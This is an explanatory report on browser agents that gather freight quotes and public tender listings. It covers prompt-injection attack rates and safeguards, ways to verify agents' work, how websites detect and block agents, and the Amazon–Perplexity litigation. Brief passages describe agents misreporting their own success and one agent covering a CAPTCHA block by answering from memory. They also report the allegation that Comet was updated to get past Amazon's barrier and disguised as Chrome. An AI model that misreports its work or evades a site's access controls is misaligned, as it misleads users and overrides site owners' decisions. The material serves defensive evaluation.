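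The exporter's agent would be most exposed on freight marketplaces and other sites where strangers can post text, and probably less so on a carrier's own form. The possible damage depends on what the agent can reach, so one that checks public tender portals without logging in could do much less harm than one working inside the company's accounts.

In July, Anthropic published attack rates for browser use in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The agent sees the attack in all 129 of the test's scenarios, and professional testers' attacks get ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran its models both without safeguards and with auto mode, which checks incoming content for injected instructions and blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous.

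| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode made the most difference, cutting successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from roughly 400 to one. A fairly vulnerable model with good safeguards therefore did better than the strongest model without any. When no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true share that an attacker could break might still be as high as about 2%, even if new scenarios were just like these.

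Agents that operate the whole screen have also become harder to attack. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on a screen-based system without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a similar test of Opus 5, which gave attackers 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, Anthropic found that 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario.

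The card also compares models from different companies, using a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against two smaller GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks also succeeded more often when the text arrived through tools and outside content than when it arrived directly in the chat.

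Resistance to known attacks may not last. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%, up from 2.0% on the old version. Some of that rise may come from changes in how Gray Swan ran the test. Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0% overall, but attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a screen, compared with 0.3% in coding. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%.

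These percentages apply only when an agent encounters an attack, and no figures show how often that happens on ordinary sites. The tests also favour the attackers, who know the scenarios and can try repeatedly without anyone noticing. But a determined attacker can invent an attack that no benchmark includes. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge, and The Decoder reports that the company has acknowledged it may never fully solve the problem.

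### Checking the page

Users can check an agent's work in several ways, some much more thoroughly tested than others. The most direct is to have the harness compare the page with what should be there. For a quote, it would read the weight, both postcodes, the currency and the selected options from the page, and reject the result if any differed from the order.

In the login experiment, the agent judged its own success from the final page and misread it, while a simple test the developer had written beforehand exposed every false report. Checks after each action detect errors but don't necessarily correct them. Han's harness notified its model when a click had changed nothing, but the model often repeated the click.

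A tender search is harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the right list contains. The building firm could check the list for a tender it knows is still open. If it is missing, the agent probably left a filter on or never reached the full list. The harness can also compare the number of results shown on the portal with the number of rows the agent returned.

### Keeping a screenshot

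The harness can save a screenshot of the page where the agent found each price. This takes few resources and lets the clerk check the spreadsheet against the screenshot in a few seconds. It would probably catch many cases where an agent finds the right page but copies the wrong figure. The harness should take the screenshot itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

A screenshot is less useful as evidence for another AI model. In the small test of AI judges by Anupam and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 79% when it saw only the written record of the agents' steps, and fell to 48% when it saw only images of the screen. GPT-4o is an older model, so a current one may read images much better. A screenshot also can't show a filter that the user would have to scroll up to see.

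### Asking a second model

Wang and colleagues tested several safeguards on the same permission pages. They told the agent to grant only the minimum permissions, had it check its own choice, or passed the choice to a second copy of the model. In the version they recommend, the agent writes out the available options as plain text. The second copy judges the choice from that text and never sees the page, so highlighting and default settings can't influence it directly. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and the second copy makes the final decision.

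The table shows how often GPT-6 Luna completed the task with the correct permission.

| What the page does with the broad permission | No safeguard | Told to grant the minimum | Checks its own choice | Second copy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral page) | 88% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Highlights it | 64% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Preselects it | 46% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Highlights and preselects it | 40% | 56% | 98% | 100% |

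Instructions alone helped least. Similarly, when Ersoy and colleagues warned agents about a particular dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, the agents' susceptibility dropped by about 32%, but they still fell for the pattern 43% of the time.

Luna did almost as well checking its own choice as having a second copy check it, but weaker models needed the second copy. On the most misleading pages, Qwen3.5-9B's correct results rose from 12% with no safeguard to 26% with self-checking and 100% with a second copy. The second copy used 14% more tokens, averaged over all the single-permission tests. When a task required two permissions, however, Qwen got none of those pages right with the second copy, while Luna got them all right. A harness that relies on a weak model to check itself may look safe on simple forms and fail on longer ones.

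A badly designed check can also stop good work. When pages asked for extra confirmations, a checker that followed a fixed rule cut the share of tasks Luna completed from 96% to 36%.

A second model is most useful when it works from different information. Two copies that read the same misleading label in a page's code will probably make the same mistake, as Merj's agent did when it clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. Instead, one copy could read the page's code while the other reads the screenshot. If a check catches 80% of silent errors, it cuts the 5% error rate in the earlier example to 1%. The share of twelve-price comparisons with at least one wrong price then falls from 46% to 11%.

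### Approval before submission

The last safeguard is a person who approves each form before the agent submits it. The agent fills in everything and stops, as some agents in ClawBench did without being asked. Approval is most useful for forms that go to a salesperson, because nobody can take back a wrong request once it arrives.

None of these studies measured how many errors human approval catches. Misleading pages also fool people, who fell for 31% of the dark patterns in tests by Cuvin and colleagues. A clerk who checks a form against an order has an easier job, because the order already lists the right values.

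*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that showing users too little of an agent's work undermines their oversight, while showing too much can overwhelm them. A clerk given a log of 300 clicks will probably stop reading it. The clerk can more easily check a short list of the addresses, weight, dimensions and selected extras, shown next to the same items from the order.

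Approval could still save most of the clerk's time. People took a median of 266 seconds on ClawBench's tasks, and at that rate filling in twelve forms by hand would take about 53 minutes. If the clerk needs 30 seconds to approve each form, all twelve take six minutes. The clerk would still have to check the prices that come back, because the agent could submit a correct form and then read the result from the wrong row.

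## How websites admit, block and identify agents

Some of the exporter's twelve forms may never reach the clerk for approval because the carrier's site blocks the agent first. The site may show a CAPTCHA, an error page or a notice that it doesn't allow automated visitors. A model that is better at filling in forms may not help, since the site's owner has decided to keep agents out.

### Refusals in test results

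Benchmarks tend either to count a site's refusal as the agent's failure or to leave out sites that refuse agents. ClawBench counts refusals, and eight of the 26 failed runs that its researchers read closely had met a bot check. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents handle the same task when different people phrase it in their own words, leaves those sites out. Its researchers took 38 live tasks from the 200 in Odysseys, dropping sites that block automated access, duplicates and tasks that were pure navigation. Its scores therefore can't show how often a site would refuse an agent.

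An agent can also hide from the user that a website blocked it. An early version of Han's agent answered from memory when it met a CAPTCHA. The final version can submit an empty answer if it can't reach the information. The empty answer is better for the exporter, because a remembered price could be years old and would look like any other price in the spreadsheet.

Removing tasks from a benchmark can change a published score substantially. Suppose an agent completes 388 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, or 60.3%. Its developers then remove 107 tasks on sites that blocked the agent or changed, including 17 it had completed. Its score rises to 371 of 536, or 69.2%, although the agent is the same. The higher figure describes its skill on sites it can access, and the lower one is closer to what a user would experience.

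If an agent fails every task on the sites that refuse it, then

overall success = share of tasks on open sites × success rate on open sites.

Suppose ten of the exporter's twelve carriers admit the agent, and it gets the right price from those ten 90% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 75%. A better model that succeeds 95% of the time on those ten sites would raise this to 79%. Persuading the other two carriers to admit the agent would raise it to 90% without a better model, if their forms are no harder than the rest.

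The formula also limits how high an agent can score. If 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were on sites that block the agent, it could score at most 93.3%. Two teams testing the same agent may face different limits, because a site can admit the agent from one network and block it from another.

### What a website can observe

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The file is only a request, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found widespread violations by AI companies' bots. It also cites a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block bots. To enforce a rule against agents, an owner first has to recognise them.

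Kang and colleagues built a system called MARK to test how well a site can identify agents using only the information available to the site itself. MARK records four kinds of information.

| What the site records | Examples |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | The gaps between one page request and the next |
| Traits of the connection | The encryption methods that the visitor's software offers when it opens a secure connection |
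| Headers | The lines of information sent with each request, including the browser's name and version |
| Behaviour on the page | Mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing |

The researchers set up a website and sent six agents to it: three commercial agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the open-source agents AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, each running GPT-5.4-mini. People and three traditional web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, visited the same site with the same instructions. The pages included a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and a confirmation that took between 1.5 and 3 seconds to appear.

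A simple classifier, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the recorded traits, identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy. Some agents sent headers that were inconsistent with one another, unlike a normal browser's. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network traffic but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently. After only three requests, the classifier scored above 60% on F1, a measure that combines how many visitors of each type it finds with how often its identifications are right. A site can make a rough guess early and a better one after the visitor has used the page.

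The 100% figure comes from one website and a fixed list of visitors. On the open web, a site has to deal with agents it has never seen, new versions of familiar ones, and people with unusual browsers. Even a small error rate matters when most visitors are human. If a check catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of people, and one visit in a hundred comes from an agent, a carrier that blocked every flagged visit would turn away about as many human customers as agents. That is a good reason to show a CAPTCHA instead.

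### A test of merchants instead of agents

When an agent fails on a live site, the cause may be the agent, the site refusing access, or a page that lacks the information the agent needs. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (October 2026), De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues try to separate these causes by keeping the task fixed and comparing merchants. Their benchmark measures whether a merchant's site admits an agent, whether the published terms are precise enough to decide a purchase, and whether any evidence of those terms would remain afterwards.

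A site may treat some kinds of visitors differently from others, so the researchers use three: a simple program that gives its own name and its operator's, an automated browser that also identifies itself, and an ordinary browser in which an AI assistant works while a person approves each step. If a site blocks either of the first two, the researchers record the barrier and don't try to get past it.

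The readiness score combines twenty measurements in five groups.

| Group | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and discovery | 15% | Whether the agent can reach and read the offer |
| Offer identification | 25% | The exact product or version, its price and its availability |
| Material terms | 25% | Total cost, delivery, and returns or cancellation |
| Operability | 20% | Whether buttons, selections and requirements are clear |
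| Evidence and recourse | 15% | Who the seller is, and what would support a dispute |

The score depends on how clearly a merchant states its terms, not on how generous they are. A merchant that plainly says "no refunds" passes the test on returns.

The researchers checked access to 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients. At 105 of them, or 18.9%, neither declared visitor could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for travel. The travel figure comes from only 35 sites, so the true share for similar sites could be from about 28% to 59%.

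These figures don't predict how many carriers would refuse the exporter's agent. Reading the home page is the easiest part, and three of the four merchants given the full assessment refused the declared visitors at the pages with the offers. But sites may admit a well-known company's agent while refusing an unfamiliar research program. The sample also consists of merchants that take online payments, so it probably contains few regional hauliers.

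An agent admitted to a website may still lack the information it needs. The researchers scored 330 merchants with online stores and collected enough evidence to rank only 115 of them. Those 115 had a median score of 89 or 90, but across all 330, the agent could determine the total cost at only 18. One resort's page listed a nightly rate, including a mandatory charge, but didn't mention tax, so the agent couldn't tell from it whether the stay fitted the budget. The agent could still reject the offer because the cancellation rule was exact.

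A web page can follow pricing law and still leave an agent unable to check whether a purchase fits its budget. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show the total price, but it lets them leave out government charges until later. An exporter's agent has the same problem when a carrier's quote doesn't mention the fuel surcharge, and it should record the total as unknown.

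De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. They chose the weights themselves, and they haven't shown that a high score leads to more sales or fewer disputes.

### Signed requests

A browser normally identifies itself in a header called the user agent, but any program can send any name. Several proposals would have agents sign their requests instead, using a pair of cryptographic keys. The company that runs the agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the site's address and the time, and the site checks the signature against the published key. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and including the time makes it harder to reuse an old signature.

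A valid signature shows which company's agent sent the request, but not whether the agent is following its user's instructions correctly. The site can still refuse to let the agent in.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests when it launched in July 2025. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began recognising signed bots that year. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe other proposals, including files listing what agents may do on a site and machine-readable access terms that produce signed receipts.

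Payment companies have a more immediate reason to identify agents, because somebody has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Card networks have added ways to identify agents and record what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what the user wants and what is in the basket, and it requires the merchant to sign the checkout. These systems work only where a merchant has adopted them. They also can't show that the basket matched the user's request, so every signature could still be valid if the exporter's agent booked a shipment with the wrong weight.

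Agents currently have little incentive to identify themselves on sites that would block them for it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues mention a large network whose default setting for newly added domains blocks agents from any page with advertising. Signatures would help most if site owners used them to grant limited access. A carrier could, for example, allow ten quotes a day for each customer whose agent signs its requests.

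### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The leading court case about agents on other companies' websites concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*, Amazon's terms of service prohibit automated tools such as robots and data mining.

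On 19 August 2025, Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customer accounts with a technical barrier. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that restored access, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 31 October, in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that it stop. Amazon sued four days later.

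The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a precedent that favored Amazon, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026, a district court in California found that Amazon would probably win and barred Comet from Amazon's site. The appeals court had put that order on hold by 17 March, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

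On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the decision depended on how the Assistant works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's site, with the Assistant as a tool. In the Facebook case, by contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform.

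The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law instead of hacking law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

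The August ruling gives agents limited protection. It concerns a temporary order, so the district court can still reach a different conclusion with fuller evidence. It covers only the two anti-hacking laws. The judges also noted that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company communicates directly with the website, might be treated differently.

This last point could matter when a company chooses an agent. An agent that works in the exporter's own browser resembles Comet much more than a cloud browser does, because a cloud browser opens the carrier's site from the AI company's computer. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the user's computer as a relay. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside the United States, so an exporter in Leeds can't rely on it for a British or French carrier's website.

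### Terms of service

In a footnote quoted in McCarthy's post, the judges stated that the ruling didn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through private terms for its users. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also be the one breaking its terms.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, raises this problem in his comments on the case. Amazon might now be able to bring claims against Perplexity's users. A carrier is probably more likely to close the exporter's account or withdraw its discount than to bring a claim. Before using an agent on the website of a carrier where it has an account, the exporter should check the terms for words such as "robots" or "automated means" and, if the wording is unclear, ask the carrier.

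On 20 September, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Unlike Comet, Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and the August ruling was decided on where the agent ran.

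### The owner's case and the user's case

Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Meta's Muse AI assistant, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their own history. It argues that a company offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

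Some of these arguments also apply to a small carrier. A flood of automated quote requests could slow its site or waste its salespeople's time, and a competitor could use an agent to copy its prices. If an agent enters the wrong weight, the carrier may have to deal with the dispute. An owner can't manage these risks well without knowing which visitors are agents.

Users can reply that the account and the decision to buy are theirs, and that an agent is a tool like the browser. Perplexity has made this argument from the start. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company says that Comet keeps login details on the user's device and that Amazon cares more about showing advertisements than about making shopping easier. Meta similarly says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

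Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed a joint brief (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed another, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws (Knight Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

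Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the advertisements. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which had more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The security concerns may still be valid, but these motives make a blanket refusal weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous.

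Goldman describes a legal dilemma. If any site can create a legal barrier just by writing one into its terms, people risk liability for ordinary activities unless they check that they have permission everywhere they go. But Amazon had expressed its wishes clearly, and owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. If agents identified themselves, an owner could limit or refuse a particular agent because of what it does. That would settle part of the disagreement, but not whether an owner may refuse an identified agent that causes no harm and does only what a paying customer asks.

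### Public tender portals

The building firm has a stronger claim to access than a shopper on Amazon, because public bodies publish tenders for companies to read. For larger contracts, the European Union's 2014 procurement directive generally requires public buyers to give free, unrestricted and full electronic access to the tender documents. But that rule doesn't settle whether a portal may block an automated visitor or require a CAPTCHA.

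A portal's owner still has legitimate reasons to limit automated visits, especially if hundreds of firms send agents to an old council server every morning. The building firm can reduce the load by visiting each portal once a day, outside busy hours, and by using an official data feed where there is one. If a portal's terms forbid automated access, the firm can ask the council for permission or have someone check that portal by hand.

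## Reports from use: shipping quotes, tender listings and similar work

*When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* (Roy and Das, 2026) describes how companies buy freight today. A small shipper fills in each carrier's form, compares the quotes by hand, and then types the booking into the chosen carrier's system. A large shipper sends the shipment's details through APIs or EDI (electronic data interchange, an older way for companies' computers to swap business documents), but still has to convert them into each carrier's format. Roy and Das are IBM consultants who favour giving buyers their own agents.

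### A quote from start to finish

Suppose the exporter's pallet is 1.2 metres long, 0.8 wide and 1.5 high, and weighs 300 kg. The clerk writes one order record with the collection and delivery addresses, the measurements, the contents, the collection date and any special needs, such as a delivery address without a loading dock. The agent fills in each carrier's form from that record, so all twelve carriers price the same shipment.

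The first errors occur in the addresses. Central Lyon has nine postcodes, and a carrier's drop-down list may put the wrong district at the top. Many sites show a summary page before the price, where the harness can compare the postcode with the one in the order.

Weight is riskier because a wrong number often looks acceptable. If the agent types 300 for a 300 kg pallet into a box that expects pounds, the site prices a pallet of 136 kg and shows no error. Carriers also charge for space. A common rule in European road freight counts each cubic metre as 333 kg, so this pallet, at 1.44 cubic metres, counts as about 480 kg. If the agent leaves a preset height of one metre unchanged, the pallet counts as only 320 kg. The quote would then be too low, and the carrier would correct the bill after measuring the pallet.

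Carriers in the United States usually also need a freight class, a standard category for shipments that share a truck (less-than-truckload, or LTL, freight). The class depends on factors such as density and fragility. C.H. Robinson, a large US logistics company, reports that the class and code in customers' emailed orders may be missing or wrong. A carrier may hold misclassified freight for inspection, issue a new invoice and charge more. C.H. Robinson built an AI agent to work out the class. According to Tank Transport (2025), the agent takes about 10 seconds for an unfamiliar shipment and as little as 3 for a familiar one, while an employee can need 10 to 15 minutes to look up one code. These company figures don't cover accuracy. An exporter that ships to the US would do better to settle the class once, with someone who knows the product, and keep it in the order record than to let an agent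 choose it again on each form.

If the exporter's session on a carrier's site has expired, the site may still give a price, but it will be the public price without the account's discount. The harness can check that the company's name appears on the page before it accepts the figure.

The quoted prices may not cover the same things. Suppose the exporter wants a price that includes fuel and delivery with a tail-lift, the platform that lowers a pallet from the truck, but excludes insurance and VAT. The table shows three invented quotes, with the euro at £0.86.

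| Carrier | Price shown | Adjustment | Comparable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £228 | None | £228.00 |
| B | £176 | Add a 20% fuel surcharge and £30 for the tail-lift | £241.20 |
| C | €262 | Remove €17 of preselected insurance and convert to pounds | £210.70 |

Carrier B looks cheapest but turns out to be the most expensive, so the agent has to collect the parts of each price separately, and an ordinary program should do the arithmetic. Carrier B's fuel percentage may be on another page of its site and may change every week or month. The spreadsheet also needs each quote's expiry date and delivery time, because a two-day service and a six-day service can't be compared on price alone.

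Some carriers don't show prices on their websites. A salesperson emails the quote hours or days later, after the agent's run has ended. A person or another program then has to match the email to the right request, which is much easier if the agent saved the reference number from the confirmation page.

### A tender search from start to finish

The building firm should first find out which tenders it can get without an agent clicking through a website. TED's *Developers' corner for reusers* describes a search API that anyone can use without an account. TED also offers a file of all the notices for any day and direct links to each notice in any official EU language. It strongly recommends the API to technical users, partly to keep its web pages free for ordinary visitors. According to TED's developer documentation, a clerk can build and test an expert search on the website, and a developer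 can then send the same query through the API.

TED leaves out a lot of smaller work. Below the EU's size thresholds, publishing there is voluntary and national rules apply, according to the European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard. Only about 20% of calls for tenders used to be accessible in a single place, according to data.europa.eu's *Europe's public procurement data space*. The new data space is meant to fix this by combining national sources. So far it holds data from TED, Austria, Germany, Finland and Norway, according to the Public Procurement Data Space itself. It is designed more for analysing procurement than for alerting bidders each morning, so for now the firm still needs the local portals.

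The General Services Administration runs SAM.gov, the central US site for federal contracts, and documents its API in *Get Opportunities Public API*. Users need a free account and a key, and the number of requests per day is limited. A program can filter by date, place and industry code, and the response includes links to the attachments. If a request doesn't set the number of records, the documented default is one, so a program could report a single tender on a day with forty. The response also gives the total number of matches, so a program can catch the mistake by comparing that total with the number of records it received.

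On the remaining portals, the agent has to search. Some portals use standard codes for types of work, and others have only a keyword box. A firm that repairs roofs needs to search for "Dachsanierung" in Germany and "réfection de toiture" in France, along with the vaguer phrases that officials use. A language model is better at this than a fixed script. It can also open a notice with a title such as "Works at the primary school" and check whether the work includes the roof. A broad search followed by reading the notices is safer than a narrow search, because the firm never sees what a narrow search leaves out.

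The agent should set the region, status and date range filters every time instead of relying on the portal's saved settings, then check them on the results page. It also has to go through every page of results.

The agent then collects the tender documents. The notice may be public while the drawings and bills of quantities are behind a registration page. The harness can check that the number of files saved matches the number listed on the portal. Bidders' questions and the buyer's answers may arrive later and can change what the firm has to offer. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) compares how Latin American portals publish these exchanges. Chile's portal exports them to Excel for each tender, while Panama's puts them in PDFs among the tender documents, so an agent that handles Chile's portal well may need a different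 method for Panama's. Several jurisdictions also have legal or technical barriers to bulk collection.

The same tender may appear on a city's portal, a regional one and TED, sometimes in different languages. The buyer's reference number is the best way to spot duplicates. Without one, the firm can compare the buyer, the deadline and the estimated value. Matching on titles alone is risky because a council may split one school project into roofing and electrical contracts with nearly identical titles. When in doubt, the program should keep both entries, since a wrong merge can hide a contract and a duplicate only wastes a minute of somebody's time.

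To recognise new notices, the firm keeps a list of those it has already seen. It should save each notice's contents as well as its reference number, because a buyer can extend a deadline or change a requirement without changing the number. SAM.gov's API, for example, returns only the latest active version of a notice, so a firm has to compare it with an earlier saved copy to see what changed.

### Thirty portals every morning

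Suppose data feeds cover 30 of the firm's 60 portals and an agent checks the other 30. Checking N portals is like doing a task with N steps. If each check succeeds with probability s, and failures are independent, all N checks succeed with probability sᴺ, and N × (1 − s) checks fail on average.

| Success per portal | All 30 checked correctly | Portals missed, on average | All 60 checked correctly |
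|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 3 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 | 55% |
| 99.8% | 94% | 0.06 | 89% |

If the agent succeeds on 95% of checks, which would be an excellent score on any live benchmark, the firm gets a complete list about one morning in five. To get a complete list on 95% of mornings, the agent could fail only about once in 585 checks.

As with the exporter's prices, catching four out of five failures cuts the silent ones from 5% of checks to 1%. If the agent reports those failures itself, the clerk repeats about 1.2 portal checks by hand each morning, and the final list is complete 74% of the time, the same as with an agent that succeeds on 99% of checks.

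If the agent searches the last 14 days on every run and a portal fails on Tuesday, Wednesday's run still picks up Tuesday's notices, and the agent removes repeats using its list of known notices. A search limited to notices published since yesterday would miss Tuesday's permanently. If a portal has a 5% chance of failing each day and the failures are independent, the chance of it failing five days in a row is about one in three million.

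An agent's failures are often concentrated on particular portals. If a council redesigns its tender portal, the agent may fail there every day until somebody notices, and the firm misses every tender from that council in the meantime, however good the agent's average is. A record for each portal is therefore more useful than a daily average. If a portal that normally lists several notices a week has shown nothing new for two weeks, a person should open it.

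### What freight companies report

C.H. Robinson has published the most figures in this field, all of them self-reported. Some cover missed pickups, when a truck fails to collect a less-than-truckload (LTL) shipment as planned. According to FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL's missed pickup problem*, staff used to spend over half the day on these cases, checking carriers' websites, making calls and updating records. A January 2026 press release from C.H. Robinson states that AI agents now handle 95% of the checks and save more than 350 hours of work a day, roughly the working day of 44 people. FreightWaves reports that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%.

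C.H. Robinson's agents don't appear to click through websites. One agent contacts the carrier and another decides what to do next. The company's slides from May show a phone call in which the agent asks whether a shipment was picked up, and the system passes exceptions to a person. The company replaced website checks with phone calls, which also need no API. It automated 95% of the checks, but FreightWaves gives no error rate.

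Its quoting agent also works differently from the exporter's, because it reads incoming messages and gives the company's own prices instead of looking for prices on other companies' websites. In Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), chief executive Dave Bozeman says that the agent answers every request in 31 seconds, whereas staff answered about 60% and could take 20 minutes. Supply Chain Dive describes agents that also handle emailed orders and tell requests for full trucks from requests for shared ones. Bozeman's figures are a poor guide to how fast an agent could fill in twelve forms, but the exporter might avoid some of those forms by emailing a broker that answers in half a minute.

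People elsewhere in shipping do checks that a browser agent might take over. For example, Vijay Harrell, who runs the software provider TradeLanes, told a trade symposium that exporters or their logistics providers have traditionally learned of ship schedule changes by periodically checking carriers' and terminals' websites (S&P Global, 2025). His company's product now sends exporters automated messages about these changes.

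The closest match to the exporter's problem is HappyRobot, a company whose AI workers negotiate rates by phone and email. According to Sacra's investor research note *AI Browser Agents for Logistics*, when a customer's portal has no API, a browser agent logs in, enters the details, downloads files and updates records, so nobody has to type in what the voice agent agreed. The note shows what companies are buying such agents for but gives no failure rates, so a broker can't tell whether staff have to correct one entry in a hundred or one in five.

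Case reports also leave out failed projects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is more systematic than most, with 20 interview-based case studies of agents in several industries, but 14 of those systems were in full production and the other six were in final pilots. If a hundred brokers tried browser agents on carrier portals and eighty gave up, a study like this would draw its cases only from the other twenty. Such reports are good evidence that a job can be automated and that doing so is worthwhile for somebody. A new buyer can't work out the odds of success from them, and the buyer's portals may be harder to automate than the ones in the report.

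### Tender work at a software firm

A more independent account comes from XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees that bids for public contracts. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight of its product owners, who manage what a development team builds. Two of them work on tenders with TenderZen, a commercial tool the company has used since September 2025.

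TenderZen's agents search procurement platforms across Europe, including municipal ones, and filter the results against a company's profile. The tool then extracts requirements, deadlines and quality criteria from the documents, and points out requirements the company may not meet. Staff also use it to match past projects to a bid, but they have to upload the project descriptions by hand.

The team handles about 30 tenders a day. It spends about an hour choosing the promising ones, then 1.5 to 2 hours studying three to five of them in detail. Steghöfer reports that the tool cut the time to evaluate one tender from four hours to 30 minutes. At the old rate, three to five tenders would have taken 12 to 20 hours a day, which two people with other duties could hardly have spent. So the tool probably let the team study more tenders closely, and multiplying the 3.5 hours saved per tender by the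 number of tenders would exaggerate the total saving.

One of the two users said that TenderZen's analyses don't refer to the original documents. A complex tender can have up to 30 documents of 20 to 30 pages each, so checking one extracted deadline could mean searching up to 900 pages. A page number beside each extracted fact would let the reader check it in a few seconds, and the building firm should look for this feature before it considers speed.

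The study doesn't count missed tenders or wrongly extracted requirements, and its times come from interviews, not a timed comparison. Steghöfer is XITASO's head of research and innovation, and he interviewed colleagues chosen because they already used AI. But he has no stake in selling TenderZen, which sets his account apart from the freight figures. The study is also limited as evidence about operating websites through the screen, because such a tool can take notices from data feeds where they exist. It does support the building firm's order of work, which is to search widely, filter quickly, and keep people's time for the few tenders that matter.

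### What people ask browser agents to do

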